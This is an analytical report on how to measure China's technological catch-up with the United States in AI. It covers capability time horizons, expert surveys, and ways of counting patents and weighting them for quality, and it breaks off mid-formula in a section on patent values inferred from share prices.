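# Measuring China's technological catch-up and what it implies for the AI competition with the West

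## What catching up means and how a gap can be expressed

Technological catch-up happens when a follower gets closer to the technological frontier, which is the best performance or knowledge that anyone has reached in a field at a given time. In artificial intelligence (AI), the United States has mostly held the frontier, and China is the follower that American policymakers watch most closely. Many comparisons also include Europe. Governments, AI companies and commentators measure the distance by counting patents, papers and researchers, comparing models' scores on tests, and estimating how many months Chinese models trail American ones. They use the results to argue about export controls on chips, public spending and how fast AI development should go.

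China's government set its own goals in July 2017, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. By 2020, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries in AI technology and applications. By 2025, it was to achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory and lead the world in some technologies and applications. By 2030, it was to lead in theory, technology and applications, and be the world's main centre of AI innovation. The plan also set targets for the size of the core AI industry of more than 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion (about $150 billion at the 2017 exchange rate) in 2030. Statisticians can check whether the industry met these targets, but it is harder to check whether China leads the world because the plan doesn't specify how to measure leadership.

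### Levels, lags and rates

A level gap compares the leader and the follower on some scale at one moment, as a difference or a ratio. If one country's best model solves 80 of 100 test problems and another's solves 60, the difference is 20 points and the ratio is 1.33. A time lag is the time between the leader reaching a given level and the follower reaching it. If the leader's model reaches that level in January and the follower's reaches it in July, the lag is six months. The relative rate of progress compares how fast the two are improving, which determines whether the gap is closing.

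Different measures of a gap can give conflicting answers. Suppose a follower's score doubles from 10 to 20 while the leader's rises from 100 to 120. The follower has grown five times as fast in percentage terms, and the ratio between the scores has fallen from 10 to 6, but the difference has grown from 90 points to 100. An analyst could honestly report that the follower is catching up or that it is falling behind, depending on the measure used.

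If both sides improve exponentially and the leader's level doubles every d months, a follower that is L months behind trails by a factor of 2^(L/d). The lag stays constant as long as the follower doubles at the same pace. If the follower doubles every f months, the lag changes by 1 − d/f months every month. For example, if the leader doubles every 3.6 months and the follower every three, the lag shrinks by 0.2 months per month, and a seven-month lag takes 35 months to close. If the follower doubles every four months instead, the lag grows by 1.2 months each year.

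### A seven-month lag at two speeds

This can be tried on a widely used AI scale, the "time horizon" estimated by METR, a California non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each model on every task six times and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours.

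METR (2026) estimates that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If a follower is seven months behind, the leader's horizon is twice the follower's at the old pace and about 3.85 times as long, or 2^(7/3.6), at the new one. The best public models that Kinniment and colleagues tested reached up to 27 hours on a set of newer and harder tasks, so a follower seven months behind would reach 13.5 hours at the old pace and about 7 hours at the new one.

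So a follower can keep the same lag in months and still fall much further behind in capability. Its lag can also shrink without it gaining on the leader. If a follower always had half the leader's horizon, its lag would fall from 7 months to 3.6 when the frontier sped up. An estimate of "months behind" therefore means little unless we know how fast the frontier was moving in those months.

How seriously to take the ratio of 3.85 depends on the scale. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, unlike temperature, where a degree Celsius always represents the same amount of warming. Time horizons don't quite escape this problem, even though they are measured in minutes. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks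 and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty climbs steadily above 30 minutes. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

The doubling time looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be off if METR's harder tasks drew stronger human testers, a possible bias that remains untested.

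A time lag avoids much of this trouble because it needs only a ranking. To date when a follower matched the leader's old model, an analyst has to judge which of two models is better, but not by how much. Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change the lag as long as the models stay in the same order. That is a good reason to state gaps in months. The drawback is that a month doesn't represent a fixed amount of progress.

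### From inputs to use

Besides choosing between levels and lags, analysts have to choose which stage of technological development to measure. Researchers use money, chips and trained staff to produce knowledge, some of which appears in papers and patents. Companies use that knowledge to build products, which people and firms eventually use.

Budgets, chip counts and head counts measure inputs. China spent more than 3.9 trillion yuan (about $565 billion) on research and development in 2025, according to The Star's *China extends tech lead over South Korea and surpasses Japan* (2026). That was 2.8% of its economic output, above the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but the figure doesn't measure what the money bought. Counts of papers and patents measure research output, but only what researchers chose to publish or patent, so they miss trade secrets and the unpublished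 methods of AI companies. Test scores measure products. Adoption surveys, sales and productivity figures measure use, and some scholars regard diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, as a better yardstick than the quality of the best model.

A country can lead at one link and trail at another. A laboratory that a government funds this year may publish in two years and sell something in five, so a lead in spending is at most a hint about the future. A lead in use partly reflects research done long ago, possibly in another country.

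### Why latecomers can move fast

Economic historians have long explained why followers often grow faster than leaders. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), Alexander Gerschenkron drew on nineteenth-century Germany and Russia to argue that a backward country can borrow techniques that others have already paid to develop, and that the bigger the backlog of techniques, the faster it can grow. Borrowing on that scale took institutions that Britain had not needed to industrialize, such as investment banks in Germany and the state in Russia. Moses Abramovitz, in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (1986), added that a follower needs "social capability", roughly the education and institutions to use what it borrows, and that catch-up slows as the backlog shrinks. At the frontier there is nothing left to copy, so a country has to fund its own experiments, including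 the failures. Some followers do go on to lead. The United States overtook Britain, but it had a huge home market and abundant natural resources as well as British techniques.

Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps had already put the self-limiting part of catch-up into an equation in 1966. In their model, the frontier T grows at a steady rate λ, and each year the follower, at level A, closes a fraction φ of the remaining gap. The follower's growth rate is therefore φ(T − A)/A. This rate falls as the gap narrows until it equals λ, at which point catching up stops and (T − A)/A = λ/φ. If the frontier grows by 2% a year and the follower closes 10% of the gap a year, the leader stays 20% ahead permanently. If the frontier's growth doubles to 4%, the leader's edge doubles to 40%, but the time lag only falls from about nine years to a little over eight. A pure imitator's time lag depends mostly on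 how quickly it copies, while its level gap also depends on how quickly the leader advances. To get ahead, it needs some source of progress other than the leader.

### Asking experts

No test or count covers a whole field such as AI or batteries from basic research to sales. One alternative is to ask specialists to judge the gap. South Korea, which competes with China in chips, displays and batteries, has done this for years. Every two years, its Ministry of Science and ICT assesses core technologies in 11 fields, using an expert survey and an analysis of papers and patents. It reports each economy's level as a percentage of the leader's and how many years that economy trails.

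In the latest edition, for 2024, the ministry set the United States at 100% and put the European Union at 93.8%, China at 86.8%, Japan at 86.2% and South Korea at 82.8%, as The Star reported. China was 2.1 years behind the United States, down from three years in 2022. China's level in 2022 was 82.6%, below Japan's, according to Zhang (2024), in *South Korea Overtaken by China for the First Time in 11 Key Fields*. The EU's level fell from 94.7% over the same two years. In a narrower group of 50 strategic technologies, China's lag was 1.4 years, 0.8 years less than in 2022, according to Suo (2026), in *China Overtakes South Korea in Battery Technology Too*.

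Those figures combine AI with fields from construction to farming. *Recent Changes in the AI Technology Levels of Korea and Major Countries* (Bong, 2024) gives results for AI alone from 2018 to 2022, taken from a separate South Korean government survey of information technology. Over those years, China rose from 88.1% of the American level to 92.5%, and Europe from 90.1% to 92.4%. There were large differences behind the near-tie in 2022.

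| AI in 2022 (United States = 100% and 0 years) | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Overall level | 92.5% | 92.4% |
| Basic research | 92.0% | 95.7% |
| Applied research | 92.7% | 92.6% |
| Commercialisation | 92.9% | 88.8% |
| Years behind, "learning intelligence" | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Years behind, "single intelligence" | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Years behind, "composite intelligence" | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Europe's experts were producing better science than China's, but Europe's companies were doing less with it. Over the longer term, SPRi, the South Korean software policy institute that also published Bong's article, reported that China's overall AI lag shrank from about 2.3 years in 2016 to 0.8 in 2021, while Europe's barely changed. These findings describe the field around the launch of ChatGPT, so they show China's earlier catch-up but are a poor guide to the current position.

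The "years behind" in the AI survey are, as Bong explains, the time a country will probably need to reach the leader's present level. This makes them a forecast of the follower's speed, and they can differ a lot from the lag t − s. In the earlier example, the follower is seven months behind a leader that doubles every 3.6 months. It would need almost 14 months to reach the leader's present level if it doubled every seven months, and under six months if it doubled every three.

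Between 2021 and 2022, the experts lowered their estimate of China's overall AI level from 93.3% to 92.5%. Its lag did not change in learning and single intelligence, and grew by 0.1 years in composite intelligence. A faster-moving frontier would produce that pattern, though a change of 0.8 points in a survey of opinions may be noise. Levels and lags can also rank countries differently. Suo reported that in chips and displays, the 2024 assessment put China ahead of South Korea on level (91.5% to 91.2%) but behind it on time, with a lag of 0.8 years compared with 0.7.

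Survey estimates also depend on who is asked and about what. Asia Economy's *Korean Industrial Technology Level 0.9 Years Behind the US* reports that a survey of 2,722 experts across 25 sectors put South Korean industrial technology 0.9 years behind the United States in 2023. The ministry's figures for South Korea were 3.2 years in 2022 and 2.8 in 2024. The Korea Times (2025) reported a survey of only 39 people in which China had overtaken South Korea in semiconductors since 2022. The ministry's own series is not fully comparable over time, because the 2020 edition covered 120 technologies, according to Kim's *Korean Technology Level, 3.3 Years Behind the US*, and the later ones cover 136.

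Changes between editions of a survey that uses the same questions and a large panel deserve more trust than the gap in years that any single edition reports. But they are not independent of the other evidence on China, because the ministry includes papers and patents in its assessment and its experts presumably read the same news as everyone else. Citing the assessment to support a patent count therefore partly counts the patents twice.

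## Counting patents, and what inflates the count

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for up to 20 years in exchange for publishing how it works. Patents are a popular measure of research output because patent offices keep dated, public records that anyone can count. By that measure, China is far ahead. Applicants in China filed 1.9 million patent applications in 2025, almost four times the 489,766 from applicants in the United States, according to Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026), which reports figures from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency. Applicants in Germany, the most active in Europe, filed 132,714. But an application is only a request for a patent, and filing one in China costs little.

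### From filing to grant

Those totals cover invention patents, China's main class, which are comparable to US utility patents. China also has "utility models", which expire sooner and meet a lower standard. Applicants in China filed 3.2 million utility models and 1.8 million invention patent applications in 2024, according to WIPO's *Patents highlights*. A count that mixes the two is almost three times the count of invention patents alone.

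China's patent office, the China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA), handles invention patent applications as follows. The fees come from CNIPA's fee schedule and the deadlines from Articles 34 and 35 of the Patent Law, as posted by China Daily (2014).

1. The applicant files and pays 900 yuan (about $130), plus 50 yuan for printing.
2. After a preliminary check, CNIPA publishes the application within 18 months of filing, or earlier if the applicant asks.
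3. The applicant has three years from filing to request "substantive examination", in which an examiner judges whether the invention is new, not obvious and useful. This costs another 2,500 yuan (about $360).
4. If the applicant makes no request and has no good reason for the delay, the law treats the application as withdrawn.
5. If the applicant does make one, the examiner grants or rejects the patent. The owner of a granted patent then pays annual fees to keep it in force.

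CNIPA therefore publishes many applications that no examiner has assessed, and some never reach an examiner. *Creating the China Patent Dataset* (Lerner, Narain and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the main difficulties of working with Chinese patent data. Some applicants drop out for ordinary reasons, since they may learn within the three years that their invention won't sell, and dropping out saves them 2,500 yuan. But an applicant who only wanted to have filed something has no reason to pay for an examination.

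More Chinese patent applications are probably rejected than lapse for lack of an examination request. According to WIPO, CNIPA granted 1.04 million patents in 2024, rejected nearly half a million applications and reported about 136,500 as withdrawn or abandoned. Rejections were almost 30% of these outcomes and withdrawals about 8%. If the withdrawals include every application that lapsed for lack of a request, unexamined filings inflate the Chinese total much less than filings that fail examination. WIPO warns that these shares are not true grant rates, partly because a rejection may not be final.

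Careless use of the databases can inflate the count further. A successful Chinese application produces at least two publications, one for the application and one for the grant, and the databases hold both. When Lerner and colleagues downloaded the European Patent Office's records of Chinese invention patents, they got 18.5 million rows for 13.7 million applications, so counting rows would have overstated the number of applications by 35%. They also found an application with two grants on the same day under different numbers.

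Researchers don't agree on what counts as a Chinese patent either. Lerner and colleagues include applications that never led to a grant, because they see no clear distinction between applications and grants in China. Boeing, Brandt and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation*, use "patent" as shorthand for an application. Studies of American patents usually count only grants, so a reader who compares totals from two papers may be comparing applications with grants.

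### What rewarded filing

Chinese applicants filed 560,681 patent applications in 2012 and 1.58 million in 2022, according to Rice Business' *A New Way To Interpret China's Patent Boom*. Boeing and colleagues report that grants by China's patent office (CNIPA) rose by 23.5% a year between 2000 and 2018, roughly a 45-fold increase. Grants by the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) rose by 4.3% a year over the same period, roughly doubling. CNIPA first granted more patents than the USPTO in 2015.

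Government money explains some of this. Haiyang Li and Zhijing Zhu found that subsidies and performance targets encouraged filing for the sake of volume, according to a summary by Rice University's business school. Lerner and colleagues note that many of the "patent quotas" set by local governments and companies appear to count applications, not grants. Suppose a city pays 2,000 yuan for each application. A company that spends 950 yuan on filing makes a profit whether or not the idea is any good, but loses that profit if it also pays for an examination. The city's officials can also report the application immediately, years before an examiner rules on it.

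In January 2021, CNIPA told local governments to stop subsidizing applications by the end of June and to phase out subsidies for granted patents by 2025. Companies with an annual income below 1 million yuan and individuals with an annual income below 60,000 yuan can still get an 85% discount, which lowers the filing fee to 135 yuan and the examination fee to 375 yuan. By March 2026, CNIPA was checking applicants' stated incomes against tax and other records, according to the National Law Review.

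Applications from China kept growing after the 2021 order. According to WIPO's yearly totals, they rose by 6.8% in 2021, about 3% in 2022, 3.7% in 2023 and 9.4% in 2024. The slowdown in 2022 and 2023 is what one would expect if subsidies had been supporting some of the filing, but the recovery suggests that applicants had other reasons to file, or that local governments found other ways to reward them.

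A high volume of patent applications doesn't prove that the count is inflated. In 2024, according to WIPO, Chinese residents filed 4,977 applications at home for every $100 billion of economic output, compared with 4,150 in Japan and 1,053 in the United States. South Korea led this ranking in earlier years. China's rate is similar to those of its East Asian neighbours, while the American rate is close to Germany's 1,241 and Sweden's 1,015. Subsidies and quotas are a good reason to distrust growth in Chinese applications as a measure of growth in invention, but we can't tell from them how much of that growth to discount.

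### Finding the AI patents

Neither CNIPA nor the USPTO has an official category for AI patents, so researchers have to pick them out from millions of others. USPTO researchers labelled examples of AI and non-AI patents by hand in eight branches of the field, such as machine learning, speech, computer vision, planning and AI hardware. They then trained a neural network on these examples to sort the rest.

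Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, used the same examples to tune PatentSBERTa, a language model already trained on many patent texts. They built a separate yes-or-no classifier for each branch, trained it on 80% of the examples and tested it on the rest. They dropped one branch, evolutionary computation, because it had too few examples. They count a patent as AI if the classifiers place it in at least one of the other seven branches. They ran the classifiers on about 7.7 million US patents granted from 1976 to 2023 and 5.4 million Chinese patents granted from 2010 to 2023.

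Precision and recall measure how well such a classifier works. Precision is the share of flagged patents that are about AI, and recall is the share of AI patents that the classifier flags. Suppose a batch of 1,000 patents includes 100 about AI, and a classifier flags 80 patents, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 60 out of 80, or 75%, and its recall is 60 out of 100, or 60%.

Fang and colleagues report a precision of 97.0% and a recall of 91.3% for their classifier. In their test, 449 of its 463 flags were correct, and it missed 43 of the 492 patents it should have flagged. They report that the USPTO's classifier reached only 40.5% precision and 37.5% recall. Those figures are for the office's first model, from 2022, and come from a different test set, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. The office has since updated its model but, according to Fang and colleagues, did not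 publish the same test results for the new version.

A poor classifier can still produce a reasonable total, because false alarms offset misses. In the example above, the classifier flagged 80 patents when there were 100 real ones, so its total was 80% of the true number. This ratio equals recall divided by precision, and it is 93% for the USPTO's model and 94% for the new one. So the new classifier's main advantage is in picking the right patents, which matters most when researchers study who owns them or what they cite.

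Its precision also depends on how common AI patents are. They made up a fifth of the test examples, but only about 3% of Chinese grants in 2014, by Fang and colleagues' own count. At that share, the same rate of false alarms would lower precision to about 80%, so the early Chinese figures are probably less reliable than the recent ones.

Fang and colleagues ran their classifier on English versions of the Chinese abstracts and claims. They labelled no Chinese patents by hand, but checked the results indirectly. The Chinese patents the classifier flagged cited American AI patents more heavily than other Chinese patents did, and their vocabulary was closer to that of American AI patents. This is good evidence that the classifier finds AI patents in China, but it doesn't show that its precision there is close to 97%.

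The counts for 2023 were as follows.

| Patents granted in 2023 | China (CNIPA) | United States (USPTO) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI patents | 183,302 | 48,197 | 3.8 |
| All patents | 895,488 | 227,499 | 3.9 |
| AI share | 20.5% | 21.2% | |

Fang and colleagues write that China's AI patent total exceeds the American one by "approximately a factor of two", but their figures for 2023 give a ratio of 3.8. SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a summary from a Stanford University centre on China's economy, gives the ratio as "nearly four times". The totals for 2010 to 2023 are almost equal, at 651,629 in China and 659,504 in the United States, so they don't support a factor of two either. China only overtook the United States in AI patents granted per year in 2020.

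The ratio of 3.8 may be too high. WIPO's figures imply that the USPTO granted about 315,000 patents in 2023, while Fang and colleagues count 227,499. For China the two sources are close, at about 921,000 and 895,488. The study therefore seems to be missing more than a quarter of that year's US grants, which would also exaggerate the fall in US patenting it describes since 2020. Applying the study's AI shares to WIPO's totals gives about 188,500 AI patents in China and 66,800 in the United States, a ratio of 2.8.

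Whichever ratio is right, China's lead in AI patents reflects its lead in patents of all kinds, because AI's share of grants was nearly the same at both offices in 2023. Between 2014 and 2023, that share rose from 3% to 20.5% in China and from 15% to 21.2% in the United States. Subsidies that inflated every field equally would leave the shares unchanged, so the rise in China is decent evidence that Chinese inventors turned towards AI.

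They turned towards AI in a very broad sense, since this definition covers a fifth of all patents. The largest branch is planning, with about 14% of all patents in both countries. Natural language processing, the branch closest to chatbots, is the smallest of the seven, and in the United States it peaked at 7,930 patents in 2020. The data also end in 2023, when patenting of generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, was taking off. WIPO found more new inventions in that field in 2024 and 2025 than in the previous ten years combined, according to Kangxin's *WIPO Report Shows GenAI Patent Applications Tripled in Two Years* (2026). Six of the top ten applicants were based in China, but the number of new inventions was growing faster in the United States.

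### Whose patents each office grants

The figures 183,302 and 48,197 count patents granted by the Chinese and American patent offices, wherever the inventors are from. A patent only applies where an office has granted it, so a Japanese company that wants to protect a camera in the American market needs an American patent. Five of the ten largest holders of "US" AI patents in Fang and colleagues' data are Japanese or South Korean companies (Canon, Samsung, Sony, Fujitsu and Toshiba).

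By the late 2010s, foreign applicants filed only about 10% of applications at CNIPA but received about 55% of US grants, according to Boeing and colleagues. Their share in China had been above half in almost every year until the mid-2000s, when domestic filing took off. The US figure still looks about right, since North American owners received 148,686 US patents in 2024, less than half of the total, according to IFI Claims' *2024 Trends & Insights*.

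WIPO's figures for applications in all fields show how much depends on the way one counts.

| Applications in 2024 | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received by the country's patent office | 1,828,054 | 603,194 | 3.0 |
| Filed by residents at home | 1,672,001 | 270,295 | 6.2 |
| Filed by residents at home and abroad | 1,796,738 | 503,265 | 3.6 |

The last row counts an invention once for every office that receives an application for it. This raises the American total more than the Chinese one, because applicants in the United States file almost half of their applications abroad and those in China only about 7%.

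Counting only domestic applicants makes China's lead in AI patents larger. If foreigners' share of AI patents in each country is the same as their share of all patents, about 21,700 of the 48,197 American AI patents in 2023 went to applicants in the United States, and about 165,000 of the 183,302 Chinese ones went to applicants in China. The ratio of Chinese to American patents then doubles from 3.8 to 7.6, or from 2.8 to 5.6 with WIPO's totals. This is a rough estimate, because the 10% foreign share for China is a share of applications, and foreigners may be more likely than locals to have theirs granted. If foreigners held a fifth of Chinese AI grants, the ratio would be 6.8 instead of 7.6.

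The two main problems with the raw count bias the comparison in opposite directions. Cheap, subsidized filing makes China look more inventive than it is, while counting by patent office adds the patents of Japanese, South Korean and European companies to the US total. Correcting only one of these problems can shift the result a long way toward either country, depending on which one is corrected.

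"Nationality" is also a loose term here. WIPO assigns an application to the country where the first-named applicant, usually a company, resides. An invention by an engineer in Beijing working for an American firm may therefore count as American or Chinese, depending on which branch of the firm files the application.

### Who holds the AI patents

Large companies dominate AI patenting in the United States. IBM holds the most patents in all seven branches that Fang and colleagues kept, and Microsoft is second in all but computer vision, where Canon is second. No university appears in the top ten of any branch. In the mid-2010s, the top 1% of patent holders held just over half of AI patents.

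China's top ten is more mixed, with five companies and five universities. Tencent and Baidu, two internet companies, come first and second. The other companies are Huawei, Alibaba and State Grid, the state-owned electricity company, and the universities include Tsinghua and Zhejiang. As in the United States, the top 1% of patent holders have increased their share over time.

AI patenting has been spreading out faster in China than in the United States, but Chinese patenting remains more concentrated in its original centres. Fang and colleagues took the ten places in each country with the most AI patents in the early years and tracked the share of patenting that happened elsewhere. That share rose from about 13% to 26% in China, while in the United States it has been close to 50% since 2010. Fang and colleagues describe Chinese AI patenting as more geographically diffuse, but their measure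 doesn't quite show that.

The prominence of universities and state companies matters because they may patent to meet official targets, with little intention of using the invention. Patents are often valued using stock prices, but this doesn't work for universities, which have no shares. Fang and colleagues looked instead at whose AI patents private Chinese firms cite, adjusting for how many patents each group holds. With scores scaled to add up to 1, state companies scored 0.321, research institutions (including universities) 0.212 and other private firms 0.467. Fang and colleagues add the first two to get 0.533 and conclude that private firms are more likely to build on the state sector's inventions than on each other's. But this compares two groups with one, and if private firms had no preference, each group would score 0.333 and the two state-sector groups together 0.667. After adjusting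 for patent holdings, private firms cite one another about 1.5 times as often as they cite state companies and 2.2 times as often as they cite research institutions. They do make some use of the state sector's AI patents, but less than Fang and colleagues suggest.

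## Weighting patents by citations, foreign filings and market value

A raw count gives a trivial patent the same weight as an important one. Researchers usually correct for this by counting only patents that the owner took out abroad, weighting patents by the citations they receive from later ones, or estimating a patent's value from its owner's share price. Each method relies on an assumption about how applicants, examiners or investors behave.

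### Patents taken out abroad

A company has to pay fees and hire lawyers, and often translators, in each country where it wants to protect an invention. Counting only foreign patents assumes that companies know roughly which inventions are worth that expense.

In 2024, China led the United States by six to one in patent applications filed at home but trailed by almost two to one in applications filed abroad. WIPO's figures imply about 125,000 foreign applications from China and 233,000 from the United States.

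A stricter version counts only inventions with patents from several major offices, traditionally the American, European and Japanese ones. This puts Chinese applicants at a disadvantage because they need three foreign patents to qualify, while American, European and Japanese companies need two in addition to one from their home office.

Foreign patents also vary in quality. Jiang, Shi and Jefferson (2020), in *Measuring China's International Technology Catchup*, compared the patents that foreign offices granted to applicants from China, the United States, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Germany and France. China's total surged between 2010 and 2017, narrowing its gap with several large rich economies. These gains were less impressive after Jiang and colleagues adjusted for quality. In semiconductors, the quality of Chinese patents fell sharply while their number rose.

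The quality-weighted total can rise even when average quality falls. If the number of patents triples and their average quality halves, the total rises by 50%. But the fall in average quality does mean that an analyst can't treat a foreign patent from 2017 as equivalent to one from 2010. The semiconductor result may not apply to other fields. Lerner, Narain and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese Sputnik Moments?*, used measures based on patents' text and found no decline in the quality of Chinese patents relative to American ones in the technologies that the US Defense Department considers critical.

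More seriously, companies file abroad for reasons besides quality. A Chinese company that sells software only to Chinese hospitals has little use for an American patent, however good its software is, while a Chinese phone maker expanding into Europe may patent even minor features there. Some of the surge between 2010 and 2017 therefore probably reflects Chinese companies' move into foreign markets.

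Trade conflict would have the opposite effect, because a company that expects tariffs or sanctions to shut it out of the American market has less reason to pay for American patents. Jiang and colleagues' data end just before the United States began raising tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018. In later data, a fall in the number of Chinese filings abroad could mean weaker inventions or just fewer customers, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

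### What a citation measures

A forward citation is a later patent's reference to an earlier one. Weighting by citations assumes that the earlier patent influenced the later one, which is only partly true because patent citations serve a legal purpose. The front page of a patent lists earlier inventions that bear on whether the new one deserves protection. Lawyers, examiners and third parties can add to this list, so it may include inventions the inventor had never heard of.

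Patents also cite earlier inventions in their main text, which inventors often help to write. Verluise (2022), in *Essays on the Diffusion of Innovation*, reports that he and three colleagues extracted almost 64 million of these citations from US patents. They found a surprisingly low correlation between how often a patent was cited in other patents' texts and how often it was cited on their front pages. A ranking of important patents therefore depends a good deal on which citations the researcher counts.

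Citations also take time to accumulate. Suppose every patent receives one citation a year, and the average Chinese patent is two years old while the average American one is ten. The average American patent will have five times as many citations without being any better. Researchers can avoid this by comparing patents of the same age, but the newest ones will still have too few citations to judge their quality. This matters more for China than for the United States because so many Chinese patents are recent.

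Finally, patent offices have different citation practices, and patents tend to cite others from the same country, so a Chinese patent with three citations from Chinese patents isn't necessarily less influential than an American one with ten from American patents.

### Two industries out of 22

*Technological catch-up* (Zhu and Li, 2025) tries to deal with several of these problems at once. It uses more than 5 million patents that the USPTO granted between 1983 and 2017, so every patent had passed the same office's examination. Its measure, "quality-weighted revealed innovation advantage" (QRIA), accounts for how often later patents in the industry cite an invention, how many patent offices its owner filed in, and how broadly it shaped later work.

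The name recalls an older index called revealed technological advantage. This index divides an industry's share of a country's patents by its share of the world's patents:

advantage = (P_ij / P_i) / (W_j / W)

Here P_ij is country i's patent count in industry j, P_i is its count in all industries, and W_j and W are the corresponding counts for the world. If drugs make up 10% of a country's patents and 5% of the world's, the country scores 2 in drugs. A quality-weighted version would replace each count with a sum of quality scores.

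Like AI's share of a country's patents, this index is unaffected by subsidies that inflate every field equally. But it measures specialization as much as strength, so a country with 100 drug patents out of 1,000 scores twice as high as one with 2,000 out of 40,000. A country also cannot raise its score in every industry at once, because a larger share for one means a smaller share for the others.

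Unlike the older index, QRIA also measures each industry against the worldwide standard for that industry, according to Rice Business. This should make it a better measure of strength. But it places India among the global leaders in pharmaceuticals and chemicals, which suggests that specialization still strongly affects the scores.

By this measure, only two of China's 22 manufacturing industries narrowed the gap with the global leaders: computer, electronic and optical products, and electrical equipment. The others fell further behind or stayed close to average. China's score in motor vehicles got worse. Zhu and Li also found that QRIA tracks countries' GDP per person more closely than patent counts do. This is some evidence that QRIA measures something useful about whole economies, but it doesn't show that its scores for individual industries are right.

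Zhu and Li's electronics category includes phones, computers and network equipment as well as chips, so their result may be consistent with Jiang and colleagues' finding that the quality of Chinese semiconductor patents fell. China could have gained on the leaders in the category as a whole while its chip patents got worse.

Zhu and Li attribute the two successes to rapid technological change in these industries, which wears away the advantages of established companies. Suppose a newcomer adds as much knowledge each year as a leader that has been in the business for decades. If knowledge loses 30% of its value every year, the newcomer will have 83% of the leader's useful stock after five years. If it loses only 5% a year, as it might in an industry where old designs and know-how stay relevant, the newcomer will have 23%. By the same logic, China's leads in fast-moving industries would be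 easy to lose.

Chinese companies patent only some of their inventions in the United States, while American companies routinely file there. American patent data therefore probably overstate the quality of the average Chinese invention and understate the number of good ones.

The age of the data is a more serious limitation. Patents granted in 2017 mostly describe work done several years earlier, before large language models existed and before China became a major exporter of electric cars. The poor score for motor vehicles shows why these results are an unreliable guide to China's position today. The study is better evidence that patents can boom while most industries progress slowly, as happened in China for much of this period.

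### Six frontier technologies

A single manufacturing industry can contain both new and very old technologies. Bergeaud and Verluise (2022), in *The rise of China's technological power*, looked instead at six new technologies: 3D printing, blockchain, computer vision, genome editing, hydrogen storage and self-driving vehicles. Patent offices' categories are little help in finding these, because they group inventions by technical principle rather than by use. For example, one subclass for dispensing solids included both manure spreaders and toothpaste tubes.

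Bergeaud and Verluise therefore used software to find the patents for each technology, a method they describe in *Identifying technology clusters based on automated patent landscaping* (2023).

1. Researchers collect candidates using keywords and patent classes, then read them and accept at least 300 as the "seed".
2. The software adds patents from classes that are unusually common in the seed. It then adds patents that cite these or that these cite, and repeats this step once.
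3. A text classifier removes the irrelevant ones. It learns what to remove from random unrelated patents and from the candidates that the researchers rejected.

The rejected candidates are included to train the classifier on borderline cases. For computer vision, the classifier reached a precision of 87% and a recall of 95%. Keywords alone had an average precision of 32% across the six technologies, and 9% for blockchain.

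In the early 2000s, China's patent office published almost none of the patents in these fields. By the end of the 2010s, its share of the patents published by the Chinese, American, European and Japanese offices had reached about 40% according to the results in Verluise's thesis, or 30% according to the thesis's conclusion. The American office's share stayed at about 40% and the European office's at about 10%, while the Japanese office's fell from 40% or more to about 10%.

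Bergeaud and Verluise then weighted each patent by its "radicalness", which is high if its text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. They preferred this to citations because patent offices differ so much in how they cite. The weighting made China's rise less pronounced. China had drawn level with the United States by simple count, but when patents were weighted by radicalness, it had in most cases reached the level of Japan and Europe, as they reported in a summary of the study.

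A separate citation test gave a similar result. It compared the 5% most cited patents from each office, counting only citations from US patents so that the same citation practices applied to all. In most of the six technologies, the top Chinese patents received fewer citations than the European and Japanese ones in the early 2000s but about as many by the late 2010s. In blockchain and genome editing they received more. The test can't compare China with the United States, because US patents are more likely to cite other US patents.

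These shares describe patent offices, not inventors' nationalities. Bergeaud and Verluise had poor data on where inventors lived, so they looked at where each invention was first filed. In the early 2000s, most of the frontier patents at China's office had come from abroad, mainly from the United States and Japan. By the late 2010s, about 80% were first filed in China. Chinese inventors were therefore probably behind most of the growth in numbers. The evidence on the growth in quality is weaker, since the 20% from abroad could in principle account for all of the top 5%.

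Bergeaud and Verluise also found that China's most radical patents still relied heavily on basic science from American and European laboratories, and they questioned whether China could pioneer a new technology. All six technologies in their study had existed before China's patenting took off. In 2026, ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, reported that Chinese patents in several critical technologies were closer to the scientific frontier than American ones, but such patents can still draw on another country's science.

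### Inferring value from share prices

Investors have money at stake when they judge a company's inventions, and their judgement is available immediately, while citations take years. In *Technological innovation, resource allocation, and growth* (2017), Leonid Kogan and three co-authors used this to estimate what a patent is worth to its owner. They measured how much the company's shares outperformed the market in the days around the grant, and calculated the value as

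value = M × r / (N × (1 − p))

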